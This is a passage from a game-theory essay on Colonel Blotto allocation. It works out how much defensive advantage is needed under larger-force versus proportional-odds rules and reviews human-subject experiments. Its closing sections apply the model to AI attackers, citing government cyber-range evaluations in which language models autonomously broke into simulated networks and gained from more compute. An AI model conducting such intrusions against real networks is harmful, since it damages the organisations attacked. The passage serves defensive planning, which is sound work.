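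Häfner (2012), in *Clausewitz on Auctions*, reaches a similar result for war. In his model, the larger-force rule decides each battle, but each combatant has private information about how much it values winning. The combined result of many such battles gives a reason to use the smooth ratio formula for the war as a whole.

In the running example, with 1 unit against 3 on each of 30 fronts, all three meanings give an expected loss of 7.5 fronts. The actual losses vary by very different amounts:

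| Meaning of the 25% | Typical outcome | Standard deviation, in fronts | Chance of losing 15 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent luck | Between 5 and 10 fronts lost | 2.4 | 0.3% |
| Shared uncertainty about strength | None lost (75%) or all 30 lost (25%) | 13.0 | 25% |
| Divided prize | A quarter of every front lost | 0 | 0% |

A defender that could survive the loss of ten fronts but not of thirty would be fairly safe in the first case and in serious danger in the second. The regression for $r$ cannot tell them apart, because it uses only the average chance at each force ratio. To separate them, the defender needs results from several rounds in which both sides contested many fronts. If any two fronts have a correlation of $c$ between their results, the variance of the number lost is

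$$n\,p(1-p)\,\bigl[1+(n-1)c\bigr].$$

Even a weak correlation makes a clear difference. With 30 fronts and $c=0.1$, the standard deviation rises from 2.4 to 4.7 fronts.

Shared uncertainty also affects how the defender should plan if the attacker might know its own strength. Suppose each attacking unit is worth $m$ defending units on every front, and the chance that $m$ exceeds any number $t$ is $1/(1+t)$. To someone who doesn't know $m$, each front seems to follow exactly the proportional-odds rule. An attacker that knows $m$ can send just enough units to each front it attacks to beat a known defence of 3 units per front. When $m$ is 1, it wins nine fronts, while spreading its units evenly would win none. Averaged over all values of $m$, it wins 13.5 fronts, compared with 7.5 for an even spread.

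The randomised defence from the larger-force game, with amounts drawn evenly between 0 and 6, loses 9.7 fronts on average whether or not the attacker knows $m$. That is more than the even defence loses to an uninformed attacker, but fewer than it loses to an informed one. The defender should therefore randomise if it thinks the attacker is more than about 37% likely to know its own strength, even though the past results fit an $r$ of 1.

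## Turning the winning rule into a required advantage

The calculations so far start from two budgets and give the number of fronts the defender loses. A defender planning its budget instead knows roughly what loss it can tolerate and needs to find how many units will keep its losses within that limit.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the tolerated loss share, which is at most one half. Under the larger-force rule, a randomised defence loses $1/(2\rho)$ and a known even defence loses about $1/\rho$. Under the proportional-odds rule the loss is $1/(1+\rho)$, whether or not the defence is secret. Setting each of these equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $\rho$ gives the defender advantage required:

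$$\rho_{\text{randomised}} = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}, \qquad \rho_{\text{known}} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \rho_{\text{odds}} = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

| Tolerated loss | Larger force, randomised defence | Larger force, known even defence | Proportional odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 10% | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 1% | 50 | 100 | 99 |

### How many fronts the formulas need

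The proportional-odds formula works for any number of fronts, including one. The two larger-force formulas need more.

The loss of $1/(2\rho)$ applies only when $\rho$ is at most $n/2$, so the randomised column needs at least $1/\varepsilon$ fronts. That means 4 fronts for a 25% loss, 10 for a 10% loss and 100 for a 1% loss. If the fronts differ in value, Bichler and Ghosh's condition similarly implies that no single front may be worth more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the total.

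With fewer fronts, the defender needs less than the formula suggests, because an attacker with a strict budget can never send more than that budget to one front. Solving Roberson's corrected loss formula for $\rho$ gives

$$\rho = n\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon n}{2}\right), \qquad \frac{2}{n^2}\le\varepsilon\le\frac1n.$$

For a 1% loss, a defender with 30 fronts that wins ties at the attacker's full budget needs an advantage of 25.5 instead of 50. It needs 18 with 20 fronts and 37.5 with 50 fronts.

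An even defence that the attacker knows about also needs a smaller advantage when there are few fronts, because the attacker wins whole fronts and can't use any leftover force. To lose no more than $k$ fronts, the defender only has to ensure that the attacker lacks the force to win $k+1$, which takes an advantage of $n/(k+1)$. With 30 fronts and a 10% tolerance, this is 7.5 instead of 10. With 300 fronts it is 9.7, close to the figure in the table.

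For the running example, these are the units the defender needs against an attacker with 30. The table assumes that the defender wins ties.

| Fronts lost, out of 30 | Larger force, randomised defence | Larger force, known even defence | Proportional odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 82 | 60 |
| 5 | 90 | 150 | 150 |
| 3 | 150 | 225 | 270 |
| 2 | 225 | 300 | 420 |
| 1 | 450 | 450 | 870 |
| 0 | 900 | 900 | No budget is enough |

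Some resources, such as guards or patrol boats, come only in whole units. *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (Dziubiński, 2025) solves this version of the larger-force game for several ranges of budgets. One range requires the weaker side to have at least $2(\lceil D/n\rceil-1)$ units, where $\lceil D/n\rceil$ is the stronger side's average per front, rounded up. A defender with 150 units on 30 fronts averages 5 per front, so an attacker with 30 units meets the minimum of 8.

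The required advantage for a 10% loss is still 5 in this case, as a simple plan shows. The defender puts 1 unit on each of six fronts, 3 on each of another six, and likewise for 5, 7 and 9, choosing the fronts at random. This uses exactly 150 units. If the two sides split tied fronts, an attack with $x$ units wins with probability $x/10$ for any whole number $x$ up to 10. The attacker's 30 units can therefore win at most 3 fronts on average.

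### What chance costs a strong defender

For a defender that can randomise, proportional odds multiply the required advantage by $2(1-\varepsilon)$. This is 1.5 for a 25% loss, 1.8 for a 10% loss and 1.98 for a 1% loss. The factor approaches 2 as the loss shrinks because small attacks win about twice as often under proportional odds. Suppose the defender averages $d$ units per front and the attacker sends a much smaller amount $x$. Under proportional odds, the attack wins with a probability of about $x/d$. If the larger force wins and the defender secretly draws its amount evenly between 0 and $2d$, the attack wins with probability $x/(2d)$.

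Each further reduction in losses requires exactly twice as many extra units under proportional odds as under the larger-force rule with a randomised defence. In the running example, going from 3 lost fronts to 2 takes 150 more units under proportional odds and 75 under the larger-force rule. Going from 2 to 1 takes 450 more under proportional odds and 225 under the larger-force rule.

The comparison changes if the defence is fixed and known. The formulas then give a slightly lower requirement under proportional odds, $1/\varepsilon-1$ times the attacker's budget instead of $1/\varepsilon$. But this reduction depends on having many fronts. With 30 fronts, the two requirements are equal at 5 lost fronts, and with fewer lost fronts the known defence needs fewer units under the larger-force rule. For a 10% loss, proportional odds reduce the requirement only if there are more than 90 fronts.

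A defence that is partly public needs an advantage between the two larger-force figures. If a fraction $\gamma$ of the defender's units is public and the rest is hidden, the payoffs that Paarporn and Marden report for the General Lotto game imply a required advantage of

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\varepsilon\left(1+\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\right)}.$$

For a 10% loss, the required advantage is 5.4 with half of the units public and 7.0 with 90% public. Hiding only a tenth of the units therefore removes about three fifths of the extra advantage that a fully public defence requires.

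A defender can avoid all losses only under the larger-force rule, where it needs an advantage of $n$, or 900 units in the running example. Under proportional odds, a defender with 900 units still loses 0.97 of a front on average. The gap between the two rules is therefore widest when the defender has few fronts and tolerates very little loss. To keep its loss to 1% over 30 fronts, a defender needs an advantage of 25.5 under the larger-force rule and 99 under proportional odds.

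### Required advantage at other levels of decisiveness

When the decisiveness $r$ is no more than 1, both sides spread evenly and the required advantage is

$$\rho=\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/r}.$$

Between $r=1$ and $r=2$, the same formula holds if the tolerated loss is at least $(r-1)/r$. For smaller losses, the attacker concentrates and the formula becomes

$$\rho=\frac{(r-1)^{(r-1)/r}}{r\,\varepsilon}.$$

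For $r \ge 2$, a defender using the best defence needs an advantage of $1/(2\varepsilon)$, the same as under the larger-force rule. For $r > 2$, this value is exact when budgets need to hold only on average.

| Decisiveness (r) | 25% loss | 10% loss | 1% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 81 | 9,801 |
| 0.7 | 4.8 | 23 | 709 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 99 |
| 1.5 | 2.1 | 5.3 | 53 |
| 2 or more | 2 | 5 | 50 |

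The required advantage depends far more on $r$ when $r$ is low than when it is high. For a 10% loss, it falls from 81 to 9 as $r$ rises from 0.5 to 1, but only from 5.3 to 5 between $r=1.5$ and the larger-force rule. Hwang estimates $r$ at 0.7 for European battles of the seventeenth century. If this value applied to each front separately, a defender would need 23 times the attacker's force to hold its losses to 10%.

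With 30 fronts, $r=1.5$ and a defender advantage of 5.3, the attacker does best by attacking nine fronts. It wins three of them on average, which is the tolerated 10% of the 30. With strict budgets, the 1% figures for $r$ of 1.5 and above again assume many fronts, because an attacker can't contest fewer than one front.

The bottom row also assumes that the defender randomises when $r$ is above 2. If it keeps to an even, public defence instead, the advantage it needs to hold its loss to 10% rises to 5.3 at $r=3$ and 7.2 at $r=10$, and approaches 10 as $r$ grows.

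### A defender with fewer resources than the attacker

The side with fewer resources does better when chance plays a part in deciding each front. A defender with half the attacker's resources can expect to hold 25% of the fronts under the larger-force rule and 33% under proportional odds. In the running example, a defender with 15 units against 30 can expect to hold 7.5 and 10 fronts, respectively.

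| Defender advantage (ρ) | Fronts held, larger force | Fronts held, proportional odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 9% |

The larger-force column assumes that the defender hides its allocation. A weak defender that can't hide it holds no fronts under the larger-force rule, so it gains the most when chance decides each front. With half the attacker's resources, it would then hold a third of the fronts.

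For a tolerated loss $\varepsilon$ above one half, the required advantage is $2(1-\varepsilon)$ under the larger-force rule with a randomised defence, and still $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ under proportional odds. To hold a quarter of the fronts against 30 units, the defender needs 15 units under the larger-force rule and 10 under proportional odds. As the tolerated loss approaches 100%, the larger-force requirement approaches twice the proportional-odds requirement. With strict budgets, the larger-force formula stops applying once the defender's advantage falls to $2/n$, or 1/15 with 30 fronts.

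### Shares of the total resources

It can be easier to think about the defender's share of all the resources in the contest, which is $\rho/(1+\rho)$. The three requirements become

$$\frac{1}{1+2\varepsilon}, \qquad \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad 1-\varepsilon.$$

| Tolerated loss | Larger force, randomised defence | Larger force, known even defence | Proportional odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67% | 80% | 75% |
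| 10% | 83% | 91% | 90% |
| 1% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99% |

Under proportional odds, the defender needs 90% of the resources to keep 90% of the fronts.

Stricter targets require a much larger increase in the defender's force than the change in its required share suggests. Under the larger-force rule with a randomised defence, reducing the loss from 10% to 1% raises the required share from 83% to 98%, but the defender needs ten times as many units if the attacker's budget stays the same.

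A defender can also raise its share by reducing the attacker's resources, which may take far fewer units. Suppose the defender in the running example wants to cut its expected loss to 3 fronts. The table gives three ways to do it, starting from 90 units against 30.

| Change | Larger force, randomised defence | Proportional odds |
|---|---|---|
| Add units to the defence | 60 | 180 |
| Remove units from the attacker | 12 | 20 |
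| Move units from the attacker to the defender | 10 | 18 |

Under proportional odds, removing one unit from the attacker achieves as much as adding nine to the defence. A defender that can limit what the attacker acquires should therefore compare the cost of each option.

### When units differ in effectiveness

The required advantage counts every unit equally, but one side's units may be more effective. Vu and Loiseau (2021), in *Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism*, give the example of an airport, where it may take several guards to protect a target that a single terrorist could attack successfully. They extend the larger-force game to cover such differences. Let each defending unit be worth $q$ attacking units, so that the attacker wins a front if

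$$x > q\,y.$$

If $q$ is the same on every front, the defender's budget is worth $qD$ attacking units, and its effective advantage is $q\rho$. With a randomised defence, the loss share becomes $1/(2q\rho)$.

The same substitution works under proportional odds. The attacker's chance on a front is $x/(x+qy)$, and the loss share is $1/(1+q\rho)$. So under both rules, the required advantage is the one for equally effective units divided by $q$. If it takes three guards to match one attacker, $q$ is one third and every requirement triples. To limit the loss to 10%, the defender needs 15 times the attacker's numbers under the larger-force rule with a randomised defence, 30 times with a known even defence, and 27 times under proportional odds.

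Records of past contests can provide an estimate of $q$. In the previous section's regression, the constant $a$ measures the attacker's advantage when forces are equal, and an attacking unit is worth $e^{a/r}$ defending units. If the attacker wins two thirds of the contests between equal forces, the odds are 2 to 1 and $a$ is 0.69. At $r=1$, each attacking unit is worth 2 defending units, and the requirement for a 10% loss rises from 9 to 18. At $r=2$, each is worth 1.41, and the requirement rises from 5 to 7.1. The same record at equal force therefore implies a smaller difference in effectiveness when spending is more decisive.

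Effectiveness may also vary from front to front. Kovenock and Roberson suggest that geography or earlier investment in defensive positions might give each side the advantage on some fronts. Let $q_j$ be the worth of a defending unit on front $j$. When budgets only have to hold on average, Vu and Loiseau's equations imply that the loss on each front is the same as if the defender advantage were $q_j\rho$ everywhere. Robson's solution has the same property under proportional odds. The overall loss is then the average of the losses on each front.

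In the earlier example where attacking units count triple on half of the 30 fronts, the defender loses an average of 11.25 fronts under proportional odds and 10 under the larger-force rule with a randomised defence. To reduce the loss to 10% of the fronts, it needs an advantage of 17.5 under proportional odds and 10 under the larger-force rule, about twice the usual requirements. Liu and colleagues cite several studies that combine such differences between fronts with an adjustable exponent, where a fixed-plan equilibrium does not always exist.

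Vu and Loiseau represent units already in place before the contest as a fixed amount added to one side's force on a front, whereas effectiveness multiplies whatever that side sends there. A head start of 3 units matters a great deal against an attack of 4 but very little against an attack of 40, so no single value of $q$ can represent it.

### An expected loss is not the chance of losing nothing

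A defender that tolerates a 10% loss accepts that it will probably lose some fronts. If a single breach would be a disaster, as in a computer network where one compromised machine gives access to the rest, the defender needs a different calculation.

Paarporn and Marden give the solution under the larger-force rule when the attacker needs only one win and each side has to meet its budget only on average. The attacker puts everything on one randomly chosen front, and the defender draws a single random amount and puts it on every front. In the running example, the defender has an average of 3 units on the chosen front against the attacker's average of 30. The defender has only a 5% chance of losing nothing, even though it has three times the attacker's resources and could hold 25 of the 30 fronts on average.

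For a tolerated chance $\delta$ of any breach, no greater than one half, the required advantage is

$$\rho=\frac{n}{2\delta}.$$

This is $n$ times the advantage that holds the expected loss share to the same percentage, so a defender that doubles its number of fronts must double its budget to stay equally safe. With strict budgets, an advantage of $n$ is enough to prevent every breach if the defender wins ties.

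## Working out what a wrong choice of rule costs

A defender that misjudges the winning rule may acquire too few units, divide them among the fronts by the wrong plan, or both. It can correct the division by moving units it already owns, but it can correct a shortage only by acquiring more.

### Holding too few units

Suppose a defender tolerates a 10% loss, believes that the larger force wins each front, and so acquires five times the attacker's resources. If the odds of winning a front are in fact proportional to the force each side places there, the defender does best by spreading its units evenly, and it still loses $1/(1+5)$, or 16.7%. Against an attacker with 30 units, it has 150 units and loses 5 of 30 fronts instead of 3. It would need 120 more units to reduce the loss to 3.

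The defender loses more if it also keeps the randomised plan that suits the larger-force rule. It then loses 24%, or 7.2 fronts, by a formula derived below. Of the 4.2 extra fronts lost, 2 are due to the shortage of units and 2.2 to the wrong plan.

A defender that wrongly assumes proportional odds acquires nine times the attacker's resources, more than it needs. If it keeps its even defence and the attacker anticipates this, it loses 11.1%, only slightly more than it intended. If it discovers the true rule and randomises, it loses 5.6%.

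| Tolerated loss | Sized for larger force, odds are proportional: even plan | Same, randomised plan | Sized for proportional odds, larger force wins: even plan | Same, randomised plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33% | 40% | 33% | 17% |
| 10% | 17% | 24% | 11% | 5.6% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

The 1% row assumes at least 100 fronts. For strict targets, a defender that wrongly assumes proportional odds when setting both its budget and its plan comes close to its target but uses almost twice as many units as it needs. A defender that wrongly assumes the larger-force rule for both loses more than four times as much as it intended.

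### Using the wrong plan

This comparison keeps the budget fixed and varies only the plan. Earlier sections gave the losses for three of the four combinations of plan and rule, but not for the fourth, a randomised defence under proportional odds. The calculations in this subsection and the next two are original, not published results.

Let $d$ be the defender's average per front. If the defender draws its amount evenly between 0 and $2d$, an attack with $x$ units wins with an average probability of

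$$\frac{1}{2d}\int_0^{2d}\frac{x}{x+y}\,dy = \frac{x}{2d}\ln\left(1+\frac{2d}{x}\right).$$

Each extra unit adds less to this chance than the one before, so an attacker that can't see the draws does best to spread its units evenly. It then has $d/\rho$ units on every front, and the loss share is

$$\frac{\ln(1+2\rho)}{2\rho}.$$

The table compares the plans for defender advantages of 3 and 9. It assumes that the attacker knows the true rule and the defender's plan, but not the amounts the defender has drawn. The last row is a compromise in which the defender draws evenly between 0.3 and 1.7 times its average.

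| Defence | ρ = 3, proportional odds | ρ = 3, larger force | ρ = 9, proportional odds | ρ = 9, larger force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 25% | 33% | 10% | 11% |
| Randomised | 32% | 17% | 16% | 6% |
| Compromise | 28% | 20% | 12% | 7% |

Randomising hurts the defender under proportional odds because it leaves some fronts almost undefended. In the running example, an average of five fronts hold less than 1 unit. The attacker, with a single unit on each, wins 69% of these, or about 3.5 fronts. An even defence would lose only 1.25 of the same five.

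The cost of a wrong plan is the loss it causes minus the loss under the right plan. For an even defence under the larger-force rule this is $1/(2\rho)$. For a randomised defence under proportional odds it is

$$\frac{\ln(1+2\rho)}{2\rho}-\frac{1}{1+\rho}.$$

| Defender advantage (ρ) | Cost of wrongly randomising, in percentage points | Cost of wrongly spreading evenly | Chance of the larger-force rule above which randomising is better |
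|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.9 | 25.0 | 22% |
| 3 | 7.4 | 16.7 | 31% |
| 5 | 7.3 | 10.0 | 42% |
| 7.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 50% |
| 9 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 53% |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 64% |

Wrongly randomising does less harm than wrongly spreading evenly up to a defender advantage of about 7.4, and more harm above that. A defender with an advantage of 3 should randomise if it thinks there is at least a 31% chance that the rule is "the larger force wins". With an advantage of 20, it should randomise only if it thinks that rule is nearly twice as likely as the other.

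A more cautious defender, one that minimises its worst possible loss rather than the extra loss from assuming the wrong rule, would start spreading evenly at a much smaller advantage. An even defence loses at most $1/\rho$, under the larger-force rule, and a randomised one loses at most $\ln(1+2\rho)/(2\rho)$, under proportional odds. The two are equal at an advantage of about 3.2, which is where this defender would switch.

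A defender that is unsure which rule applies does better with the compromise. At an advantage of 3, it draws a random number of units between 0.9 and 5.1 for each front and loses at most 3 percentage points more than it would with the right plan, whichever rule applies. The pairing method described for the larger-force rule keeps these draws within a strict budget.

Both the randomised plan and the compromise depend on secrecy. If the drawn amounts leak, the randomised plan's loss rises from 5 fronts to about 17 under the larger-force rule, but only from 9.7 to 10 under proportional odds.

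### When the true rule lies in between

The two rules are extremes, and many fronts probably fall between them. The next table gives the fronts lost in the running example at several levels of decisiveness. The attacker again knows the plan but not the draws. At every $r$, its best reply to the randomised plan is to spread its force evenly.

| Decisiveness (r) | Fronts lost, even defence | Fronts lost, randomised defence |
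|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 9.7 |
| 1.5 | 5.3 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Larger force wins | 9.0 | 5.0 |

The even defence is better at every $r$ below about 3.8. The case for randomising at an advantage of 3 is therefore weaker than it looked when the only alternatives were $r=1$ and the larger-force rule. Hwang's estimate of $r$ for battles of the Second World War, 3.42, is slightly below the crossover, but its margin of error extends well to either side of 3.8.

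### What the attacker has to know

The losses so far assume that the attacker replies as well as possible. Two of the wrong combinations depend on that assumption to different degrees. The next table shows three attacks in which the attacker has 30 units and the defender has 90. In the second, the attacker uses its equilibrium plan for the larger-force rule. In the third, it sends 3⅓ units to each of nine fronts chosen at random, a plan designed to beat an even defence.

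| Attack | Proportional odds, even defence | Proportional odds, randomised defence | Larger force, even defence | Larger force, randomised defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit on every front | 7.5 | 9.7 | 0 | 5 |
| Equilibrium plan for larger force | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3⅓ units on nine fronts | 4.7 | 5.1 | 9 | 5 |

Under the larger-force rule, an even defence loses nine fronts only if the attacker works out what the defender is doing. It does no worse than a randomised defence against the equilibrium attack, and loses nothing against an even spread. Under proportional odds, a randomised defence does worse than an even one against all three attacks. The attacker can win 9.7 fronts against it without knowing anything about the defender, by sending the same amount everywhere.

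The attacker can also misjudge the rule. If it concentrates its force under proportional odds, it wins about three fewer fronts against an even defence than it could have. Whether a defender can count on such mistakes, or on an attacker not noticing a fixed plan, depends on how people actually play.

### The two rules in the laboratory

The Purdue experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues is the most direct test, because the same students played under both rules. Half the sessions began with the larger-force rule and half with proportional odds, and the order made no significant difference. After every round, the students saw both sides' allocations.

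The stronger player had 200 tokens against the weaker player's 120, an advantage of 1.67, but could still have lost more boxes by following the wrong plan. Under the larger-force rule, if the stronger players had put 25 tokens in every box, a weaker player that expected this could have won four of the eight boxes (50%) with 25.5 tokens each. The stronger players actually lost 29% under that rule. Under proportional odds, they lost 36%, but could have lost 44% if they had randomised fully.

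The students therefore changed their plans in the right direction when the rule changed, but not by enough. The next table compares the observed spread of their amounts in a box with the spread the theory predicts. The predicted figures follow from the equilibrium plans, and the observed ones are averages over the eight boxes.

| Player and rule | Predicted standard deviation, in tokens | Observed |
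|---|---|---|
| Stronger, proportional odds | 0 | 7.5 |
| Weaker, proportional odds | 0 | 9.3 |
| Stronger, larger force | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Weaker, larger force | 16.6 | 15.0 |

Under the larger-force rule, the weaker player should leave each box empty with probability 0.4, or 3.2 of the eight boxes on average. When it contests a box, it should use up to 50 tokens. Students playing the weaker side often left boxes empty, as predicted, while those playing the stronger side generally put something in every box. Only 0.5% of all amounts exceeded 50. Both sides chose very small and moderately large amounts more often than the theory predicts.

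These results pool all the students and rounds, and Chowdhury and colleagues caution that individuals may have behaved quite differently from the average. If one student always puts 10 tokens in a box and another always puts 40 there, the pooled amounts look random even though each student is predictable.

Many students were predictable. In half of the sessions, students faced a new random opponent each round, and in the other half they kept the same opponent throughout. The table shows how often a player under the larger-force rule put exactly the same amount in a box as in the round before.

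| Player | Changing opponents | Same opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 52% | 18% |
| Weaker | 36% | 24% |

When their opponents changed, students also tended to put more tokens in a box they had just won, which Chowdhury and colleagues call the "hot box" effect. It disappeared when they faced the same opponent every round. Students evidently hid their plans better from an opponent who had a chance to learn them.

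Some evidence suggests that opponents punished repetition. Under the larger-force rule, among students who kept the same opponent, those who changed their amounts more from round to round earned more, up to a point. There was no such link among students whose opponents changed. But stronger players who kept the same opponent also earned more when they changed their amounts more under proportional odds, where the theory gives no reason to expect a gain, so the link may have some other cause.

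The students missed at least one pattern they could have exploited. Under the larger-force rule, the stronger players put an average of 27.0 tokens in the third box from the left and 22.3 in the last. A weaker player should therefore have favoured the last box. Instead, the weaker players put an average of 12.0 tokens there, their lowest average for any box, and 16.2 in the third. Both sides seem to have favoured the boxes on the left.

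In an earlier version of the paper, Chowdhury and colleagues explain why a fixed plan can survive when opponents change. Opponents mostly see the behaviour of the whole group, so one player's repetition is hard to detect if the others in the same role randomise properly. This protection is weaker if everyone in that role has the same habit. By the same logic, an attacker could learn a defender's standard plan from the losses of others who use it, without ever having met that defender.

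### Errors that opponents cannot use

A later experiment by Duffy and Matros (2017) shows that an opponent gains little from knowing about errors under proportional odds. In one version, 72 University of Pittsburgh students each divided 120 tokens among four prizes. When they played to maximise the total value they won, their average allocations differed from equilibrium by a few tokens.

| Value of prize | Equilibrium tokens | Average tokens |
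|---|---|---|
| 35 | 42 | 44.6 |
| 30 | 36 | 39.7 |
| 25 | 30 | 27.7 |
| 10 | 12 | 8.0 |

The students spent too little on the two least valuable prizes, but Duffy and Matros found that the best reply to their average spending was still the equilibrium allocation. The earlier formula for the best reply to a known defence gives an opponent with the same budget an average of 50.2 of the 100 points, compared with 50 if nobody made a mistake. If the larger force had won each prize, an opponent that knew the same four amounts could have won the three most valuable prizes, worth 90 points, with just over 112 tokens.

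Attackers also make mistakes under proportional odds, and one of these helps the defender. *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2010) tested both rules in a game where the attacker needs to win only one target. Under the larger-force rule, attackers chose a single random target more than 80% of the time, in line with the theory. Under proportional odds they should have divided their forces equally among the targets, but they still attacked just one almost 45% of the time. The running example counts the number of fronts won instead, so these percentages do not carry over to it. But they suggest that concentrated attacks alone are weak evidence that the larger-force rule applies.

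### From students to other attackers

The students in the experiments that compared the two rules knew which one applied. The results therefore show how people respond to a rule they understand, but not how often attackers or defenders identify the right one. The Purdue students also played only 15 rounds under each rule and earned about $25 for the whole session, whereas a professional attacker could have far more to gain and could spend months watching one defender.

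If students with an hour's experience can exploit a mistake, a defender should expect more capable attackers to do so too, and a more patient attacker may also find patterns the students missed, such as the weakly defended box on the right. A defender that faces the same attacker repeatedly should therefore plan for the full 33% loss from an even defence under the larger-force rule, at an advantage of 3. A smaller loss is more likely in a single contest with an attacker that knows nothing about the defender's habits.

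Software may not play like a student. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments in which people and large language models divided 100 campaign trips among nine states. The player who sent more trips to a state won it, and the player who won more states won the match. In a tournament with 207 plans from each group, people took all of the top ten places. Of the models' plans, 27% put more than 11 trips in exactly one state, as an almost even split does, compared with 7% of the human plans. The models also relied heavily on a few numbers, and 85% of their amounts ended in 0, 1 or 2.

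Scores varied widely between models. Each entry played 413 matches, and the average score was 206.5 points. Plans from Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294 points and those from the weakest model averaged 67, while the best human plan scored 357. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking may not hold for newer ones. Dagaev and colleagues found that people barely changed their plans when models joined the tournament. Every entrant committed to a plan in advance, so the tournament did not test whether an attacker can learn a defender's fixed plan over repeated contests, which is what matters most to such a defender.

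## Applying the calculation to an AI attacker with less compute

With more compute (processing power), an attacker can run more copies of an AI system that breaks into computer networks, or let each copy work for longer. Suppose an attacker controls 20% of the compute in a conflict and a group of defenders controls the other 80%, so the defender advantage is 4. If there are again 30 fronts and the attacker has 30 units, the defenders have 120.

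### From owned compute to expected losses

The calculation starts with a list of fronts, which here are 30 company networks of equal value. Breaking into one network gives no access to the others.

The next input is the compute that each side commits to these fronts, which may be far less than it owns. Companies use most of their chips to serve customers and train new models, which doesn't protect a network. A unit of compute may also be more effective for one side than the other, for example because that side has a better model.

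The table uses the formulas for the required advantage in reverse. Its first row assumes that both sides commit everything and use their compute equally well. The last column ignores any units the attacker has left over after winning whole fronts.

| Case | Effective advantage (ρ) | Proportional odds | Larger force, randomised defence | Larger force, known even defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything committed, equal effectiveness | 4 | 20% | 12.5% | 25% |
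| Attacker twice as effective per unit | 2 | 33% | 25% | 50% |
| Defenders commit a quarter | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Both changes | 0.5 | 67% | 75% | 100% |

Committing only a quarter of their compute hurts the defenders more than facing an attacker that is twice as effective. If both happen, the defenders become the weaker side and do better under proportional odds than under the larger-force rule.

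An attacker may hold compute back too. If it commits half of its 30 units while the defenders commit a quarter of their 120, the defenders' advantage is 30/15, or 2.

If the attacker commits all its compute, the defenders can limit their loss to 25% under the larger-force rule by committing half of theirs, provided they randomise. Under proportional odds they must commit three quarters. They cannot reduce the loss to 10% under either rule, because they own only four times the attacker's compute and would need five times as much under the larger-force rule or nine times as much under proportional odds.

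### Repeated attacks on the same network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has run the most informative public experiments on AI attackers. It builds "ranges", simulated networks for a model to attack. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

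In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model completed the range in 3 of 10 runs and got through an average of 22 of its 32 steps. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model completed the range in 6 of 10 runs and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

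AISI announced results on a harder range, Zero Energy, in December 2026. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and an infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

| Range | Model | Runs completed | 95% range for the chance of success |
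|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

On The Last Ones, the same model with the same budget sometimes won and sometimes lost. This should not happen under the larger-force rule, so luck affects single runs, but ten runs are too few to measure its effect well. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, a gap at least as wide as 3 wins against 6 in ten runs each would appear about a quarter of the time. AISI's count for another model, GPT-5.5, changed from 2 of 10, reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, to 3 of 10 in the May post.

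The Zero Energy results look more like the larger-force rule, because one model lost every run and two newer models won every run. A smooth rule could produce the same record if the newer models were far stronger than the range required. Under proportional odds, an attacker with 20 times the defence's effective force wins 95% of its runs and has a more than even chance of winning twelve in a row.

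Luck in a single run also matters less to an attacker that can try again. If each run succeeds 30% of the time and the runs are independent, ten runs give a 97% chance of at least one success. But if the defender notices a failed run and closes the route it used, later runs are no longer independent.

The Zero Energy results also give a rough figure for effectiveness. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a successful run at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, a ratio of about 2.6. If only the attacker had the newer model, and the same ratio held on every front, the defender advantage would fall from 4 to 1.6. If both sides had it and it helped them equally, the advantage would stay at 4. The ratio of costs may differ from the ratio of compute, because the price per token can differ between models.

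### Success against compute budget

More compute helps AI attackers. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tracked models' success as they used more tokens. On 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million. The newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high average number of steps, though below the full 32.

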